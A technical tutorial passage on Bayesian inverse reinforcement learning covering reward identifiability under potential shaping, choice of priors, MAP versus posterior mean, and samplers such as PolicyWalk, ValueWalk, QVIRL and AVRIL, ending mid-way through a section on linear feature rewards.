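The terms in Φ(s′) cancel on the second line, leaving Q̃(s,a). Q̃ therefore satisfies the Bellman equation, and it is the only solution when γ is below 1. Every Q-value in state s changes by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the softmax probabilities don't change.

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward corresponds to the potential Φ(s) = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. If the agent can end the task, the potential must be zero after the end, so adding a constant may affect behavior. A driver who gains 1 for every minute on the road has a reason to take longer, while one who loses 1 per minute has a reason to hurry. The walker always takes exactly one step, so adding a constant to all four cells does not affect its behavior.

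*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) introduced potential shaping, a way to change a reward without changing which policies are optimal. It proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, shaping is the only change guaranteed to keep the same policies optimal when one knows nothing else about the MDP.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that shaping accounts for all the ambiguity in IRL when the expert follows the soft, maximum-entropy model. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves the same for the Boltzmann-rational expert, provided that rewards depend only on the state and action.

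The argument for the Boltzmann-rational expert is short. Suppose the demonstrations are unlimited, so that the learner knows P(a|s) exactly. Choose any number V(s) for each state and set

Q*(s,a) = V(s) + (1/β) log[P(a|s) / max_a′ P(a′|s)].

These values reproduce the observed probabilities, and the highest of them in each state is V(s). The Bellman equation then gives exactly one reward function that leads to them:

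r(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′).

The learner can choose V freely, so one number per state remains undetermined. Cao and colleagues confirm this by counting. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers.

A perfect expert would leave far more of the reward function undetermined, because perfect choices show only which actions are best. Under the softmax, the frequency of each mistake also shows how much worse the mistaken action is. This extra information is only as reliable as the model of the mistakes. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results on people's comparisons between trajectories depend heavily on the exact form of the noise, and the same caution applies here.

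Recent work has extended these results without removing the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the soft-expert result from finite MDPs to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. With fixed transitions and a fixed starting distribution, the reward is determined up to shaping and arbitrary changes in situations the expert never encounters. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* finds counterparts of potential shaping for experts who do not discount at a constant rate.

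*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the basic result to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work on dynamic discrete choice. It also describes how econometrics and machine learning each remove the ambiguity with a normalisation, which is an extra condition on the reward. A prior is less strict, since it makes some of the equivalent rewards more probable than others without excluding any that it gives positive density.

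### Where the posterior repeats the prior

Let R and R̃ differ only by potential shaping. They have the same likelihood for every possible set of demonstrations, so Bayes' theorem gives

p(R|D) / p(R̃|D) = p(R) / p(R̃).

The demonstrations can change the total probability of a family of equivalent rewards, but the relative probabilities within the family stay the same as in the prior.

Suppose the rewards of the walker's four cells have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and σ = 2. The walker's choices depend only on differences between the cells' rewards. Under this prior, the average of the four rewards has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent of those differences, so its standard deviation stays at 1 however many demonstrations we observe.

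The choice of prior also determines which member of a family is most probable. Among the reward functions that differ from H1 by a constant, a Gaussian prior favours the one whose rewards average zero, which gives "both" 1.25 and "red only" −1.75. A Laplace prior favours the one whose median reward is zero, which is H1 itself. The walker's behaviour is no evidence for either choice.

With the full softmax likelihood, an improper uniform prior gives a posterior that cannot be normalized, however much data there is. Adding the same constant to every reward changes neither the likelihood nor the prior density, so the posterior has infinite total weight. The learner therefore needs bounded rewards or a prior that falls off for large rewards.

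Some of the posterior spread in a single state's reward may come from differences between reward functions that produce the same behaviour, so a wide spread does not necessarily mean that more demonstrations are needed. The differences in value between actions are more informative. Similarly, Bajgar and colleagues, who use Gaussian priors, model the correlations between Q-values because treating their uncertainties as independent would misrepresent what the learner knows.

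### Evidence that narrows the choice

The simplest way to reduce the ambiguity is to assume that rewards depend on the state alone, as Ramachandran and Amir do. Shaping must then add the same amount whichever action the expert takes. If each action has only one possible outcome, all the states that can follow a given state must have the same potential. Two states are linked if both can follow the same state. Cao and colleagues prove that when a chain of links connects every pair of states, the potential must be constant, so the reward is determined up to a constant. They extend the result to random outcomes if the available actions are varied enough.

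The chain can fail when the world alternates between two groups of states. In that case, adding c to the reward throughout one group and subtracting c/γ throughout the other cancels out over each pair of steps.

A fixed deadline can also help identify the reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim et al., 2021) studies tasks with a fixed number of steps, deterministic outcomes and an expert who follows the maximum-entropy model. At the last step, the expert's choices depend only on the immediate rewards. The choices one step earlier then show how the next states compare in value, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step.

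When every state can be reached from every other, a long enough task provably determines the reward up to a constant if and only if the world is aperiodic, meaning no number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop in it. In a world that alternates between two groups of states, all paths of the same length from the same start visit a given group the same number of times. Raising every reward in one group by the same amount therefore adds equally to the total reward of each of these paths, and the expert's preferences between them stay the same.

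Such a world is aperiodic if the agent can stay put in at least one state, since staying put creates a loop of length 1. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values in a maze of cheese, scents and traps to build the maze so that the mouse can stay still.

Their positive result requires actions to have deterministic outcomes. In one of their counterexamples, every action leads to a completely random state, and one state has a reward 10 units higher than the rest. The expert cannot make reaching that state more likely, so it acts at random, as it would if all the rewards were equal. An observer can learn about the value of an outcome only if the expert has some influence over whether that outcome occurs.

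The other approach is to observe the same preferences under different conditions. Suppose a person can take a prize worth u now or wait one step for a prize worth w, and waiting has no reward. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the choice depends only on u − 0.9w. If the person takes the immediate prize 52.5% of the time, that difference is 0.1. Both prizes could be worth 1, or the immediate one could be worth 0.1 and the later one 0. Potential shaping turns the first reward function into the second.

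Suppose another person with the same tastes has a discount factor of 0.5. If both prizes are worth 1, this person takes the immediate one 62% of the time. If the later prize is worthless, the figure is again 52.5%. We can therefore tell which case holds by observing both people.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Two experts with the same reward function but different discount factors or transition probabilities determine the reward up to a constant, provided that these differ enough. For any other ambiguity to remain, a change in the reward would have to be potential shaping for both experts. With n states and k actions, the potentials would have to satisfy nk equations with only 2n unknowns, which is usually impossible unless they are constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise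 describes this exception, in which the reward stays ambiguous because two different potentials, one for each environment, produce the same shaped reward.

The proof assumes that the learner knows both policies exactly. With limited data, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward if the two situations are nearly alike. Cao and colleagues point out that the equations must be numerically well conditioned for the method to work in practice. Assuming that two people have the same reward function is also a strong assumption. A shared reward function is easier to defend when the learner watches one person in two environments.

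Adding experts in the same environment helps less. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) takes a non-Bayesian approach in which each imperfect demonstrator rules out the rewards under which their behavior would be too far from optimal. The set of remaining rewards can only shrink as demonstrators join, but it always contains the constant reward, under which all behavior is optimal. If the experts' preferences differ, the learner needs a joint prior over their reward functions.

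The same examples show why a reward learned in one setting can mislead in another. The shaping term contains the old transition probabilities and discount factor, so the cancellation fails when either changes. A learner who concluded that the later prize was worthless would predict the patient person's choices correctly and the impatient person's incorrectly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, outside trivial environments, data that leave the reward ambiguous up to shaping under one discount factor cannot guarantee the right optimal policies under another.

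The problem is worse if the reward may also depend on the state that an action leads to. Suppose a step on ice leads to either of two cells with equal probability. Rewards of 0 and 0 then have the same average as rewards of 100 and −100, so no behaviour can distinguish them. If the odds change to 60:40, the first pair still averages 0 but the second averages 20. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward function that fits all the old behaviour can have any average under the new ones. Defining the reward over states, or over states and actions, removes this particular problem.

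### Ng and Russell's algorithm as a Laplace prior

Ramachandran and Amir state a theorem that connects Bayesian IRL with the preferences that Ng and Russell built into their algorithm. They claim that when the expert's policy is optimal and the learner knows all of it, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the reward function with the highest posterior density under a Laplace prior (the MAP estimate).

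Those preferences are for a large lead over the alternatives and for small rewards. Slides from Brown University (2024) describe how the algorithm puts the second into practice: it caps the rewards, which could otherwise grow indefinitely, and subtracts a penalty of λ times the sum of their absolute values. If Δ(s) is the expert's lead over the next best action in state s, the algorithm maximises

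Σ_s Δ(s) − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

among the capped rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal.

The MAP estimate maximises the sum of the log-likelihood and the log-prior. For a Laplace prior, the log-prior is −(1/b) Σ_s |R(s)| plus a constant. This has the same form as Ng and Russell's penalty, so the choice of λ reflects a belief about how large rewards tend to be. A smaller b corresponds to a larger λ.

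If a walker always chooses "both" and rewards are limited to between −1 and 1, the rewards the algorithm assigns depend on λ. When λ is below 1/3, "both" gets a reward of 1 and the other three cells get −1. When λ is between 1/3 and 1, lowering the other three cells would add more to the penalty than to the lead of "both", so only "both" has a non-zero reward. When λ is above 1, every reward is zero.

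Ramachandran and Amir do not give a proof, and the equivalence is not exact for their likelihood. It lacks the softmax normaliser, so adding a positive constant to all the rewards raises it but leaves Ng and Russell's objective unchanged. The match is closer with the full softmax. If there are two actions, the log-likelihood of the expert's choice in state s is −log(1 + exp(−βΔ(s))), which also depends only on the lead Δ(s). When βΔ(s) is small, this is approximately −log 2 + βΔ(s)/2, and maximising the posterior then amounts to maximising Ng and Russell's objective with λ = 2/(βb). When βΔ(s) is large, the log-likelihood levels off, whereas Ng and Russell's objective keeps increasing with the lead.

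The theorem is therefore best read as explaining the penalty. Like the algorithm, a MAP estimate doesn't show which other reward functions are plausible, which matters when the learner has to choose between the MAP estimate and the posterior mean.

### Priors on feature weights

Learning a separate reward for every state is impractical in a large problem. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s) = w·φ(s), as Abbeel and Ng assume, the learner can put the prior on the weights w instead. A 9 × 9 grid with eight features then has eight unknowns instead of 81. The same families of priors apply, but they now describe feature weights rather than state rewards. A Laplace prior on the weights, for example, represents the belief that most features hardly matter, even if the few that do matter affect many states.

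A prior on weights also links the rewards of different states. If the weights have independent Gaussian priors with variance τ², the rewards of two states have covariance τ² φ(s)·φ(s′), so states that share features have correlated rewards. For the walker's two features, the rewards of "red only" and "both" have a correlation of 0.71. A choice involving one state therefore provides evidence about others, including states the expert has never visited. The Ising prior also links states, but through a fixed set of neighbours.

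Restricting the reward to a few features can also reduce the ambiguity. A shaped reward is still a candidate only if it is also a weighted sum of the features, and most potentials do not produce one. In the walker's example, "neither" has no features and so always has a reward of zero, which rules out adding a constant to all four cells. Skalse and colleagues expect restrictions of this kind to shrink the set of equivalent rewards, although Cao and colleagues remark that using features does not change the problem significantly. Both can be right, because the effect depends on how few features there are and what they describe. Any reduction in ambiguity comes from the assumption about features, since the demonstrations contain no more information than before.

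Restricting rewards to weighted sums of the features gives every other reward function a prior probability of zero, which no demonstrations can raise. This rules out H1, because giving "red only" −2 and "blue only" 0 requires weights of −2 for red and 0 for blue, which would make "both" worth −2 instead of 1. The weights that best fit the walker's three choices are about 0.69 for each feature, so the learner would conclude that the walker likes being near red. Even these weights give the choices a likelihood of only 0.022, about a third of their likelihood under H1. To make H1 possible, the learner needs a feature for being near red and blue at once, and a prior over which such combinations to include.

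## Computing the posterior

For the walker, applying Bayes' theorem takes a few lines of arithmetic, because there are only three hypotheses and the Q* of each cell is its reward. But a 10 × 10 grid with an unknown reward in every state has 10¹⁰⁰ possible reward functions even if each state's reward can take only ten values, which is too many to list. Evaluating even one of them is slow, because the likelihood depends on Q*, and the learner has to solve the MDP under that reward function to compute it.

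This planning step is the bottleneck of Bayesian IRL. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that solving one complicated task with a deep network can take hours, and a sampler would have to repeat this thousands of times. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) still describes planning inside the loop as the main use of computation. Its method sorts demonstrations from different kinds of expert into groups, each with its own reward, so the amount of computation also grows with the number of trajectories and groups. It runs the calculations in parallel to address this.

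### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Most methods draw samples from the posterior instead of calculating it everywhere. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) does this with a random walk through the candidate rewards, arranged so that the walk spends time at each candidate in proportion to its posterior probability. At each step the sampler proposes a move from the current reward function R to another one, R̃. If proposals in the two directions are equally likely, it accepts the move with probability

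min(1, p(R̃|D) / p(R|D)).

The sampler always accepts a move from R to a more probable reward and sometimes accepts a move to a less probable one. If it rejects the move, it stays at R and counts R again as a sample. This decision requires only the ratio of the two posterior densities, so the normalizing constant p(D) cancels.

Suppose a sampler moves among the walker's three hypotheses, which have equal prior probabilities, and at each step proposes one of the other two at random. At H1, it accepts a move to H3 with probability 0.0156/0.0646, or 0.24. At H3, it always accepts a move to H1. If the chain is at H1 74% of the time and at H3 18% of the time, moves from H1 to H3 make up 0.74 × ½ × 0.24 of all steps and moves back make up 0.18 × ½ × 1, both about 9%. The same balance holds for the other pairs, so the chain keeps visiting the hypotheses in these proportions, which are their posterior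 probabilities.

A chain may start at an improbable point, so users discard the first samples, called the "warm-up". Successive samples resemble each other, so a million of them may carry only as much information as a few thousand independent draws. The usual measure of a sampler's speed is therefore the time per effective sample, the equivalent of one independent draw.

### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, moves on a grid of reward functions in which neighbouring points are a small distance δ apart.

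1. Pick a random reward function R on the grid.
2. Find an optimal policy π for R by policy iteration, which alternates between computing a policy's values and switching to any better actions.
3. Pick one of R's neighbours, R̃, at random.
4. Compute Q^π(s,a) under R̃ for every state and action. This is the return from taking a in s and following the old policy π afterwards.
5. Check whether any action now has a higher value than the one π takes. If so, run policy iteration again, starting from π, to get a new optimal policy π̃. If not, π is still optimal.
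6. Move to R̃ with probability min(1, p(R̃|D)/p(R|D)), and keep the policy that goes with the reward. Then return to step 3.

Steps 4 and 5 avoid most of the planning. As in Ng and Russell's condition, the state values under a fixed policy are (I − γP)⁻¹R, where P is the policy's transition matrix. The inverse does not depend on the reward, so if only one state's reward changes by δ, each state's value changes by δ times one entry of the inverse, which the sampler has already computed. When the optimal policy changes, the new one usually differs little from the old, so policy iteration takes only a few rounds.

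The small steps are still a weakness. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and the step size δ is 0.01. Crossing that range takes 200 steps in a straight line but roughly 200², or 40,000, in a random walk. With 100 states and one reward changing at a time, the total is about 4 million steps.

Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and rewards drawn from a Gaussian distribution. They simulated two imperfect experts. One learned by trial and error using Q-learning, with a learning rate set so that it came close to the optimal policy without reaching it. The other maximised its reward over a fixed number of future steps, slightly fewer than it needed to consider. For both experts, PolicyWalk with a uniform prior produced rewards closer to the true ones and policies that lost less value than Ng and Russell's algorithm did.

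The comparison favoured the Bayesian method in one respect, since Ng and Russell's algorithm assumes an optimal expert and neither expert was optimal. But PolicyWalk used the wrong prior, uniform instead of Gaussian. Ramachandran and Amir also checked the posterior in a 16-state MDP. They generated many rewards, kept those that led the simulated expert to the same trajectory, and found that PolicyWalk's samples had a similar spread. They give no chain lengths or running times, so it is unclear whether the sampler had converged in the largest problems.

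### The rapid-mixing theorem

A chain is "rapidly mixing" if the number of steps it needs to get close to its target distribution grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk mixes rapidly, in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps for N states and an error of ε. The proof requires a uniform prior and a maximum reward Rmax of order 1/N.

It rests on a 1993 result by Applegate and Kannan about random walks on a grid. Such walks are fast when the logarithm of the target density is nearly concave, which rules out separate peaks with deep valleys between them. In Bayesian IRL it is not concave, because Q* is a maximum over policies and each policy's value is linear in the reward. The proof therefore bounds the damage. With n observed choices, the sum of βQ* always lies within βnRmax/(1 − γ) of zero, so the log scores of two reward functions differ by at most

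B = 2βnRmax/(1 − γ).

The density falls short of log-concavity by at most B, and the bound on the number of steps contains a factor of e^(2B).

With β = 1, γ = 0.9, Rmax = 1 and 100 observed choices, B is 2,000 and the factor is e⁴⁰⁰⁰, so the bound is useless. The condition on Rmax keeps B from growing with N. (The proof uses N for the number of observed choices as well as the number of states, so it also assumes about one choice per state at most.)

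Ramachandran and Amir say that the condition "is not really a restriction", because one can multiply the rewards by a constant after computing their mean without changing the optimal policy. But shrinking the rewards with β fixed does change the posterior. An expert with smaller rewards chooses more randomly, so each choice carries less evidence. For the walker's four cells, a limit of 1/4 means dividing H1's rewards by 8. The three choices then favour H1 over H3 by a factor of only 1.4, down from 4.1. Multiplying the rewards by 8 afterwards doesn't recover the lost evidence. Multiplying β by 8 does, but it also returns B to its original value.

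The theorem therefore holds only when the demonstrations provide little information about the reward. Under Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood, no reward function can be more than e^B times as likely as another, however many states there are. As N grows, this fixed amount of evidence is spread over more unknown rewards, and the posterior for a typical state's reward approaches its prior. The factor e^(2B) can also be very large. If B is 20, it is about 2 × 10¹⁷. If B is 1, it is only 7.4, but then no reward function can be more than 2.7 times as likely as another. Using the full softmax at most doubles B and does not change the argument.

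PolicyWalk may still converge quickly on informative demonstrations, but the theorem does not guarantee this. Chan and van der Schaar add that the bound does not apply to infinite state spaces.

### The most probable reward or the average

A learner that needs a single reward function can avoid sampling by searching for the MAP estimate. The usual alternative is the posterior mean, which minimises the expected squared error in the rewards. Choi and Kim argue in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011) that the MAP estimate is better, because the mean averages over every reward function, including those that do not fit the expert's behaviour, and so may not fit that behaviour itself.

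Choi and Kim's example has five states in a row and γ = 0.9. Action a₁ moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and a₂ always returns to the left end. The reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, so a₁ is best in every state. The learner sees the best action in every state and has to infer the rewards at the two ends, given that both lie between 0 and 1. Even with a Gaussian prior centred on each true reward, a₂ is the better action at the left end under the posterior mean, while the MAP estimate gives the correct policy. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean gives the wrong action in two states, and the MAP estimate again gives the correct policy.

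Solving the MDP shows why. At the left end, a₁ is best only if the reward at the right end is at least 3.9 times the reward at the left, and averaging over many plausible pairs of rewards tends to give a lower ratio. The Gaussian version of the example puts the mean at a slight disadvantage, though, because cutting the priors off at 0 and 1 moves their means to 0.47 and 0.54 while their peaks stay at the true rewards. The uniform version does not have this flaw.

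Choi and Kim find the MAP estimate by gradient ascent on the log posterior. They prove that Q* is differentiable with respect to the rewards almost everywhere. Each policy is optimal for a region of reward functions, so their program stores the policies it has found and solves the MDP again only when the search enters a new region. This made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times as fast. Since the posterior can have several peaks, the method guarantees only a local maximum.

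Choi and Kim compared the MAP estimate with the posterior mean, computed with PolicyWalk, in grids of 576 and 1,024 states. With the correct Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate lost less value in all four comparisons, though the gap ranged from large (0.16 against 2.21) to small (0.77 against 0.90). With a uniform prior, it lost less value in three of the four, but its feature weights were further from the true ones than the mean's in every case. Their statement that MAP was consistently better on both measures therefore holds only for the Gaussian prior.

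In a simulated car race with 3,150 states, an expert that preferred to drive fast reached the goal in 20 steps on average. The MAP policy took 25 steps and the policy from the posterior mean took 33, because both estimates overrated speed and the mean did so more. The two policies did equally well with an expert that preferred to drive slowly. MCMC was much slower to converge in the timing tests, so part of MAP's advantage may come from the search method rather than the choice of estimate.

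The main reply is that a single point can misrepresent the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir note that IRL posteriors typically have several peaks, which makes the mean more representative than the highest peak. *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2018) similarly argues against MAP when a distribution has many peaks, and also when a problem has many unknowns, even if there is only one peak. For example, the density of 100 independent standard Gaussian variables is highest where they are all zero, but almost every draw lies about 10 units away from that point.

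*A Hierarchical Bayesian Framework for Constructing Sparsity-inducing Priors* (2010) points out that the MAP estimate also depends on the parameterization. If r has a standard Gaussian distribution, its density peaks at r = 0, but the density of e^r peaks at e^(−1), where r = −1. Similarly, the most probable Q-function may not be the one that the most probable reward function implies.

*Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) shows that separate peaks are a practical problem. Its method builds a statistical model of the likelihood and uses it to choose which reward function to try next. In a small grid and a road network, the method found several separate regions of rewards that fitted the demonstrations well. A Bayesian IRL sampler found the region around the true reward but missed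 others that were equally probable. A posterior mean from such a sampler averages over only the peaks the chain has visited.

They also give a reason not to trust the best-fitting reward. In a task where a simulated robot arm had to reach a target, the success rate fell as their search found rewards that explained the demonstrations better. The later rewards defined "reaching" so loosely that the arm did not have to approach the target.

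*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* derives a formula for the average of all rewards compatible with an expert's policy, which offers an alternative to estimating the average by sampling. The formula also covers Boltzmann-rational experts. It assumes the policy is known, so it doesn't account for the uncertainty from observing only a few choices.

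### Starting from Q-values

The methods so far propose a reward and then plan to find its Q-values. Recent methods do the reverse. They propose Q-values and obtain the reward by rearranging the Bellman equation:

r(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q*(s′,a′).

Suppose the walker has to pass through a gate before choosing a cell, and γ = 0.9. If the proposed Q-value of passing through the gate is 1.0 and the best cell is worth 1, then the reward for passing through is 1.0 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1. Computing this takes no planning, because the proposal already includes the values of the later choices.

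*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) uses this reversal in a sampler called ValueWalk. For each proposed set of Q-values, the sampler computes the rewards from the equation above, the prior from the rewards and the likelihood from the Q-values. It then accepts or rejects the Q-values and rewards together.

The prior needs a correction, because the change from rewards to Q-values stretches some regions of the space and compresses others:

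p(Q) = p(R) det(I − γP̄).

Here P̄ contains the transition probabilities from each state-action pair to the next when the agent takes the best action in every later state. The determinant changes only when one of those best actions changes, so the sampler can store it and reuse it until then. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving the determinant out made little difference in practice.

The reversal also makes it easy to compute the gradient of the posterior, which allows a more efficient kind of MCMC called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method treats the current sample as a ball on a surface whose low ground corresponds to probable values, gives the ball a random push and follows its path. Its proposals are far from the current sample but still probable, so the chain avoids PolicyWalk's tiny steps. To separate the effects of the two improvements, Bajgar and colleagues also ran PolicyWalk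 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The table shows the seconds each sampler took per effective sample in square grids.

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian steps | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At 144 states, Hamiltonian steps made PolicyWalk 13 times as fast, and starting from Q-values made sampling another 24 times as fast. PolicyWalk would take almost three days to produce a thousand effective samples, while ValueWalk would take 13 minutes. In the nine-state grid, statistical tests found no significant difference between the two samplers' posteriors.

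In that small grid, the expert heads for a corner that ends the episode. The corner may have a high reward, or it may have a mildly negative one that the expert accepts to avoid worse rewards elsewhere. A single estimate would hide this ambiguity, but the posterior includes both explanations. The corner's reward is negative only in samples where other rewards are negative too, and listing a separate range for each state would not show this dependence.

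For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a small neural network that represents the Q-function. On three standard control tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft, this took between 2 and 19 hours.

### Fitting a distribution instead of sampling

Variational inference is faster than MCMC but less exact. It chooses a convenient family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and adjusts a member q of that family until it is as close as possible to the posterior. In Bayesian IRL, this means maximising

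E_q[log P(D|R)] − KL(q ‖ p).

The first term favors distributions that make the demonstrations probable. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much q differs from the prior p.

Chan and van der Schaar brought variational inference to Bayesian IRL in 2021 with AVRIL. One neural network gives a mean and variance for each reward, and another gives a single Q-function. To keep the two consistent, AVRIL adds a term, with weight λ, that favours Q-functions whose implied rewards are probable under the first network's distribution. AVRIL has no planning loop, and it trained in 1 to 5 minutes on the control tasks that took ValueWalk hours. Chan and van der Schaar also applied it to intensive-care records, where it predicted doctors' decisions about ventilation and antibiotics more accurately than several imitation methods.

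AVRIL's weakness is that it ties the rewards to a single Q-function, which makes them look far more certain than they are. A true posterior includes many Q-functions, each with its own rewards. The results also depend heavily on λ. In a nine-state grid, Bajgar and colleagues found that λ = 0.1 produced a posterior close to the prior, while λ = 0.5 reduced the uncertainty to almost nothing in eight of the nine states.

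Their own variational method, QVIRL (August 2026), fits a joint Gaussian distribution to all the Q-values, including their correlations, then uses the rearranged Bellman equation to obtain a distribution over rewards. Two steps need approximations. One is taking the maximum of several uncertain Q-values, because the maximum of Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. QVIRL takes the maximum of two variables at a time and replaces each result with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, a method that Charles Clark published in 1961. A simpler option is to use the action with the highest mean, but this undervalues states where the best action is uncertain. If two actions have independent standard Gaussian values, the larger value averages 0.56, but the simpler option gives 0.

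The other approximation concerns the likelihood, which has to average the softmax over uncertain Q-values:

P(a|s) ≈ 1 / Σ_a′ exp(−β(μ_a − μ_a′) / √(1 + 3β²v/π²)).

Here μ_a is the mean Q-value of action a, and v is the variance of the difference between the Q-values of a and a′. The more uncertain the difference, the closer the probabilities are to equal. If β = 1 and one of two actions has a mean Q-value 1 higher than the other's, its probability is 0.73 when v is 0 and 0.66 when v is 4.

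Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL's posterior on 100 random 8 × 8 grids. Each grid had five demonstrations of up to five steps from an expert with β = 2. They used 5,000 ValueWalk samples per grid as the reference posterior, and tuned λ on separate grids to bring AVRIL as close as possible to the reference.

| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward falls in the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
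| Expert's action probability falls in the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |

A 90% credible interval is a range that, according to the posterior, has a 90% probability of containing the true value. QVIRL's intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time, while AVRIL's missed it almost half the time.

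Good coverage is necessary but doesn't prove that a method has learned much. The rewards in this test came from the same distribution that QVIRL used as its prior, so a learner that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also have covered about 90% of them. The log density is more informative. If the 3 in the stated prior, N(−1, 3), is its standard deviation, the prior alone would score about −2.52 on average, only slightly worse than QVIRL. Up to 25 observed choices provide little information about 64 rewards. The stronger evidence for QVIRL is that its posterior is much closer than AVRIL's to the reference. The test also gave the learner the expert's true β, so it checks only the computation, not the assumptions about the expert.

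QVIRL scales much further than MCMC, and Bajgar and colleagues trained it on the raw pixels of two Atari games. Its main limitation is that its Gaussian approximation can't represent skew, and some of the true reward posteriors in the nine-state grid were skewed. In continuous problems, the user also has to set a weight on the divergence from the prior. QVIRL's uncertainty estimates are trained only where there are data, so Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding transitions from outside the demonstrations.

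### Choosing a method and checking its answer

When there are only a handful of candidate rewards, the learner can calculate each posterior probability directly, as for the walker. When a few feature weights determine the reward, it is natural to sample the weights. Eight weights produce only an eight-dimensional set of possible Q-functions, and a sampler that proposed Q-values freely would almost never land in that set. The same is true of rewards built from composite features. This is why *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian steps for a structured reward and the faster ValueWalk when every state has its own random reward.

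ValueWalk is the best of these methods for inferring a separate reward for each state when there are up to a few hundred states. It can also handle small continuous problems if hours of computation are acceptable. QVIRL suits larger problems, such as those with images. A MAP search is reasonable when the task needs only one reward function and no measure of its uncertainty.

A sampler's output can look plausible long before the sampler has converged. Running several chains from different starting points helps to detect this. The standard statistic, R̂, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and should be very close to 1. Bajgar and colleagues report values of at most 1.01 for ValueWalk in the nine-state grid. R̂ cannot reveal a peak that every chain has missed, so the starting points should be far apart.

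A variational method needs a different check because it can converge to the wrong distribution. One can compare its result with MCMC on a small version of the problem. One can also draw rewards from the prior, simulate an expert for each, and check both how often the credible intervals contain the true reward and whether the posterior improves on the prior.

Predicting choices held out from the demonstrations is a test that works on real data. In the spacecraft task, AVRIL trained on one trajectory gave the expert's held-out actions an average log probability of about −10, equivalent to a probability of 0.00005 per action, although there were only four actions to choose from. A method can also predict well and still have a bad reward posterior. In the nine-state grid, AVRIL's predictions agreed with the demonstrations, but in five states the standard deviation of its rewards was below 0.2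 when it should have been between 40 and 64. A narrow posterior for a state is a clear warning sign when the demonstrations contain almost no information about that state.

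## Why a weighted sum of given features can fail

Most IRL methods for large problems define the reward as a weighted sum of features, which cannot represent H1. A learner that assumes this form will be wrong about what the walker likes, no matter how many choices it observes.

### Why weighted sums are popular

A weighted sum of features leaves fewer numbers to infer than a table with one reward per state. It can also cover infinitely many states, which a table cannot, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* uses it when the state space is infinite.

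A weighted sum also requires less computation. A policy's value is w·μ(π), so once a learner has computed the feature totals μ(π), it can find that policy's value under any other weights with one multiplication per feature. The requirement that the expert's policy outperform another policy becomes a linear inequality in the weights, which standard optimisation programs handle well.

Researchers still assume linear rewards. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, choose one partly because people can interpret its weights. They also cite Ng and Russell's argument that weighted sums are generally sufficient because the features can include any nonlinearity. The argument is sound, but whoever supplies the features must then build in the nonlinearities, which is the hard part.

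*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) lists three sources of features for robots: people write them by hand, a program learns them, or a language model proposes them from a description of the task. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) calls the choice of features critical to which rewards a robot can learn. Both papers start with a given list of candidate features and study which ones the human teacher has neglected. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a program to choose features from a candidate set, which helps only if the set contains the combination that matters.

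### The walker's preferences do not add up

In a weighted sum, a feature changes the reward by the same amount regardless of the state's other features. But for the walker, being near red lowers the reward by 2 when no blue is nearby and raises it by 1 when blue is nearby.

To see that no weights can produce this pattern, write the reward as c + w_a·a + w_b·b, where a and b are 1 if the cell is near red or near blue and 0 otherwise. Then

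r(both) − r(red only) − r(blue only) + r(neither)

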